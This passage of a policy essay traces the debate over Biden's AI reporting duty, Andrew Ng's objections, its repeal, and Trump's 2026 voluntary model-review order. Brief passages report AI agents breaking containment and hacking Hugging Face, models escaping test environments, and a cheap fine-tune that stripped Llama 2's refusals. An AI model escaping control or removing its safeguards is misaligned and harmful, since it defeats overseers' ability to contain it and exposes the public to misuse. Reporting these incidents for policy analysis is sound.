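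Legal requirements have grown considerably since the order. SB 53 requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, neither of which the order required. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order shutdowns. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous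 models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

Mowshowitz had already addressed the worry that the requirements would grow in *On the Executive Order*, which he wrote when the order came out. He called the thresholds reasonable and conservative, and summed up the duty as telling the government about a training run and its precautions, after which you "can do what you want". He granted that one could reasonably fear a regulatory ratchet in the long term, and described the order as a possible prelude to further rules, including safety requirements for sufficiently large models. But in his reply to Ng, he did not expect the reporting duty itself to expand as Ng feared.

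He was right about the duty in the order, which lasted less than fifteen months and never applied to a small developer. Ng has the stronger argument on whether governments would go on to ask for more. It is less clear that the first reporting rule caused the later ones. California's recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and a state with no history of compute thresholds might well have reacted the same way. The recommendation for standards covering every AI company comes closest so far to what Ng predicted. If it becomes law without an exemption for small firms, he will have been largely right about the outcome, though not about how it came about.

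### Policing uses after the weights are public

Ng proposed regulating applications instead, but Mowshowitz thought open-weight models made this impossible. A regulator can inspect a hospital's diagnostic software or fine a lender because these are identifiable businesses with something to lose. Someone who downloads a model to write malicious code offers no product for approval, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy or cut off the user.

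The safeguards built into a downloaded model offer little protection, because users can remove them. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They did this on a budget of under $200, and the resulting model refused almost none of those requests. A rule that governs only commercial products, and not the models themselves, would not apply to a person who did the same at home.

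But a reporting rule would not stop that person either, since a company could file its report and then publish the weights. The report was valuable as a warning, because officials might have learned of a dangerous ability while the developer could still be persuaded to wait, or while hospitals and software companies had time to prepare.

In *What the Executive Order Means for Openness in AI* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who generally favor open models, welcomed the order's lack of a licensing requirement and judged that its reporting rule was no "deal breaker" for open models. Their view counts against Ng's fears about the order as written, because they shared much of his outlook. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since the same email might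 be marketing or an attempt at fraud, and that defenses therefore belong mostly outside the model, such as in email filters.

Governments can't watch everyone who runs a model, but they can guard some of the other things an attacker needs, which partly supports Ng's position. The order did this for biology by promoting checks on companies that synthesize genetic material, an effort Mowshowitz called "clearly good". Such checks work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. However, they go beyond the rules for AI applications that Ng proposed, and a purely digital attack may involve no supplier to check.

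In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published the study of open-weight models that Biden had requested. It examined what risk these models add beyond the risk from closed models and existing technology. The agency found that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence on what the models can do, watch for signs of rising risk and keep the ability to act.

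Supporters of open models cited the first half of that finding, and Ng could too. The second half gives the government a reason to want information about the most capable models before their weights become public, while that information can still make a difference. Section 4.2 was one of the few ways the government could demand it, and Trump revoked the order less than six months after the agency reported.

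## From objection to repeal, and the order of 2026

Less than fifteen months passed between Ng's first objection to the reporting duty and its repeal. Many others attacked the order in that time, some with arguments very similar to his. But the politicians who ended it talked mostly about presidential power, competition with China and left-wing bias, and their testimony, party platform and executive orders do not mention Ng.

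### The open letter to Biden

In early November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden an open letter about the order. The signers included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, also listed the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify as signers.

Colin McNamara, an engineer who signed the letter, summarized its argument in *Open Source AI* (2023). The signers thought the order's definitions were so broad that they threatened open-source development. They argued that outsiders can find and fix biases and security flaws in open models, oversight that closed models often lack. They asked the administration to keep talking to them, and McNamara mentions no demand for repeal.

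Ng probably did not sign the letter. The Press Herald interviewed him separately as a critic and did not list him among the signers, though it named only a few of them. He told the paper that big tech's lobbyists might shape the rules at the expense of smaller companies, and that he regretted not pushing back harder against fears of extinction. He and LeCun both signed a different text from that autumn, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is easy to confuse with the letter. Its signers wanted, among other things, to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems", so it does not read as a protest against reporting.

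The letter also contained a claim that Ng is not known to have made. Andreessen Horowitz told the president that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the problem that AI models are black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can follow. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who leads research on this problem at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, and John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, later conceded the point. So although the letter expressed the same concern for open source as Ng, it isn't a reliable guide to his reasons.

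### Republican objections in Congress

By January 2024, the main complaint had shifted from open source to the president's powers. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* described a campaign by industry lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against using the Defense Production Act to make companies report. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI.

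Rounds is the most likely link between Ng and the Republican campaign, because he was one of the senators who had hosted the forum where Ng submitted his statement a month earlier. But that statement criticized compute as a measure of risk, while Rounds's objection was closer to Ng's October post on X. Rounds could easily have concluded on his own that a law from the Korean War was an odd basis for regulating software.

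Twenty state attorneys general made the legal argument at greater length in a letter to the Commerce Department that February. They also warned that government supervision of AI would "further entrench large incumbents", a worry Ng shared.

*White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024) records a House subcommittee hearing held on March 21. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired it, called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the country was not at war and AI was not going away, so the new powers had no natural end. She also feared that a government file on the most advanced AI projects would attract foreign hackers, who had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before.

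Neil Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest legal case in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that Congress wrote the Act to deal with one danger, that American industry might fail to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. The United States, he said, led the world in AI and had no shortage of it, and reports would not produce more. He joked that their main product would be "reams of filings".

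This is a better argument than Ng's remark that the Act is meant for wars and emergencies, because it concerns the purpose of the statute. The Republican witnesses overstated how new the demand for information was, however. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, and neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, could recall an earlier case. But Chilson's written testimony mentioned the industry surveys that the Commerce Department conducts under section 705.

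Chilson also said that a company approaching the threshold would have to decide whether to keep growing or "limit ourselves artificially" to avoid the reports. Ng had predicted nearly the opposite, that cheaper computing would push small companies over the threshold whether they wanted to cross it or not. Neither effect was likely to be large while the reporting requirements stayed light, since a company would be unlikely to abandon a training run costing over $100 million to avoid a little paperwork. Chilson's worry makes more sense if companies expected the reports to lead to stricter requirements.

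Thierer came closest to Ng's distinction between technology and applications. In a list of principles attached to his testimony, *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer (2024) urged lawmakers to regulate what AI systems do instead of the inputs and processes behind them. Chilson similarly observed that the country has no federal software agency but does regulate medical devices and aviation, which use software. Medical devices were also one of Ng's examples. But Thierer credited Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with the principle and recommended an article of his own on it. Thierer and Chilson had both published on the subject in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, so they did not need to get the idea from Ng's response.

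The third Republican witness, Jennifer Huddleston (2024), was from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In her own *White House Overreach on AI*, she said the order moved the country towards a system in which innovators must ask permission first, and warned that presidents rarely give back powers they have claimed.

Small companies got some attention. Representative Eric Burlison, who had worked in healthcare software for 20 years, recalled federal rules that required doctors to use approved electronic records to receive full Medicare payment. He blamed the rules for closing many record-keeping companies and leaving basically a duopoly. His example of the harm Ng predicted is more concrete than any Ng gave, but those rules governed the product itself and were far more demanding than a reporting requirement.

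Open source barely came up. Chilson's written testimony cited the open letter and worried that open projects would struggle to comply with future regulations, but he blamed the order's broad definition of AI rather than the compute threshold. Thierer mentioned an open-source model from the United Arab Emirates only as evidence of foreign competition.

Nobody at the hearing argued that compute was a poor measure of risk. Representative William Timmons mentioned the figure of 10^26 only to mock the claim that the American people had written the order, since they would have no idea what the number meant. Two of the witnesses, Chilson and Thierer, cited an essay by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, for support, but neither cited Ng.

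Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, answered that Biden had used the Act because Congress had failed to legislate. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, agreed and pointed out that half of the 31 laws this Congress had passed named post offices. Congress's inaction explains why Biden acted but does not resolve Chilson's point about what the statute allows.

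### The campaign of 2024

At a rally in Iowa on December 2, 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and to stop the use of AI to censor Americans. Ng criticized the order's compute thresholds at the Senate forum four days later, so his criticism there cannot have prompted the promise.

The Republican Party repeated the pledge in the platform it adopted in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" and complaining that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Ng would have agreed that the order hindered innovation, at least through its reporting duty, but his case included no complaint about leftwing ideas. He had begun his response to Biden by agreeing that AI applications should be fair, an aim that many Republicans considered ideological.

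That same month, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast and cited the order as one reason. Fortune (2024) reported that they had told the Biden administration it was wrong to regulate AI by technology rather than by application. Andreessen said the government was about to create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of big companies. Two prominent Trump supporters were thus making two of Ng's main arguments, although they exaggerated the threat. According to Fortune, they thought the order would regulate who could operate the largest supercomputers, but it only required the owners to report them.

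Ashley Mehra (2025) revived the argument about the Defense Production Act just before Trump took office. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, she argued that Congress had tied the Act to specific needs such as military production and critical infrastructure, and that Biden had stretched it to cover vague social harms. But much of her evidence comes from the order's opening statements of purpose, which mention fraud and discrimination. The reporting duty itself concerned models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, which have a much clearer connection to defense.

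Mehra objected to "artificial computing thresholds" because they would slow American companies in a race with China. She did not discuss whether compute predicts danger. She shared Ng's fear that large companies would capture their regulators and burden start-ups, but took it from the investor Bill Gurley. She did not want to remove every duty on developers. She thought Trump could lawfully use the same Act to make companies test their models against foreign cyberattacks, a more forceful policy than the one he later chose.

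### The revocation

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order and dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The reasons Trump gave concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy. He mentioned AI only when listing Biden's order by its number and title.

Three days later, Trump briefly explained the repeal in Executive Order 14179. He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and said he was removing policies that acted as barriers to American innovation. He told officials to review everything their agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI. Neither order discusses compute thresholds or open source.

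The table sorts the reasons in the main texts. The open letter appears as McNamara summarized it.

| Text | Misuse of emergency powers | Burden on innovation | Harm to open source | Ideology or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, October to December 2023 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Open letter, November 2023 | no | yes | yes | no |
| House hearing, March 2024 | yes | yes | barely | yes |
| Republican platform, July 2024 | no | yes | no | yes |
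| Mehra, January 2025 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | no | yes | no | yes |

The burden on innovation is the only reason common to all six, and also the least distinctive, since critics make that objection to almost any regulation. Ng's most distinctive argument, that compute is a flawed measure of risk, appears nowhere in the Republican case.

Ng may still have had some influence in private. He talked to senior officials, and lawmakers knew his work. But no document here shows that influence, and Andreessen Horowitz had a much more visible route to the White House. Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, as an adviser on AI policy.

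Other parts of Ng's case appeared in the administration's policy after the repeal. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The plan Trump had ordered, released in July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models.

### Trump's order of June 2026

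In December 2025 Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI that would override state laws. His officials kept deriding fears about AI, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that Trump, to many people's surprise, had begun to revive the idea of government review of powerful models before their release.

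Trump was going to sign an order on May 21 but decided against it at the last moment, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar text on June 2. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of "Voluntary"* (2026) cites media reports that earlier drafts had allowed a longer review than the final order's maximum of 30 days.

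Biden's order selected models mainly by the computation used to train them, whereas under Trump's order the government tests what they can do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency, and Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, say they measure "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Clark (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight*, says the 30 days precede release to trusted partners, who get a model before the general public.

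Developers can refuse to take part. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Clark notes that it requires no approval before release. Trump gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). He also ordered agencies to strengthen the defenses of government systems and critical infrastructure, and directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

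A capability test can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But officials can only test a model that exists, whereas Biden's order also covered planned ones. Under the 2026 order, the government may not learn about a model until a month before its release, by which time thieves could already have copied it.

### Why Ng accepted it

In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter to readers of The Batch that week, Ng (2026) called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise" between developing AI and protecting security. He thanked Sacks and Krishnan for their work on it and suggested that the alternative might have been very burdensome for companies that build models.

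He now agreed that there was a risk of attackers using AI to find software flaws before anyone fixed them. He attributed the push for the order to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier ones at finding such flaws. He still believed that these tools favor defenders in the long run. Until then, however, a hostile state could attack organizations that had not yet invested in looking for flaws, and he wanted to keep that period as short as possible. He called this a "legitimate risk" and found it reasonable for companies to share their models with the government voluntarily.

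This is mostly consistent with his 2023 Senate statement, in which he already made an exception for hostile states attacking weaker targets. Mythos made that exception more important. He still dismissed human extinction as a "science-fiction" fear that lobbyists use to win burdensome rules.

The letter is harder to reconcile with his principle that governments should regulate applications and leave the technology alone. The 2026 order covers models before anyone has built a product with them. It also asks more of developers than Biden's order did, because officials get to use the model instead of reading a summary of its test results. Ng had also complained when Biden treated AI as a security matter, but he does not object in the letter to Trump putting the National Security Agency in charge of the benchmarks.

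The obvious explanation is that companies can refuse. If so, in 2023 Ng objected less to the government examining models than to it forcing companies to cooperate. In the letter, he does not state this explicitly, mention compute thresholds, or compare the two orders.

Ng warned against regulating AI too much, and compared it to hair braiding. Many states require hundreds of hours of training for a license to braid hair commercially, to prevent the occasional case of lice or infection. Ng thought no regulation at all would be better. That is surely true of braiding, but only because the worst outcome is so mild. The comparison is no help in deciding how to regulate a tool that might disable a hospital's computers, and Ng himself considered the danger from such tools real.

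### Complaints that the order was too weak

Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* (2026) called the order a big first step but stressed that its provisions for the industry were voluntary. This is a serious weakness because companies that already cooperate with the government will probably keep doing so, while a developer with an alarming model and a competitor close behind has good reason to skip the review. Ng's letter doesn't discuss what should happen if a developer does skip it.

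Clark reports that some AI leaders feared the order's voluntary reviews would turn into stricter controls on releases. Ng had predicted the same of Biden's reports. He was wary of this happening under the new order too, and thought that a real risk gave lobbyists for regulation a stronger argument than talk of extinction ever had.

The technology blog Techdirt called the new framework "significantly worse" than Biden's for the small companies that Ng had wanted to protect. It argued that secrecy kept start-ups and outside researchers from learning how the government was handling the risks, which could give larger companies an advantage. The change from compute to capability adds to the problem, because a start-up could easily tell that it was far below Biden's threshold but cannot predict how its model will do on a classified test.
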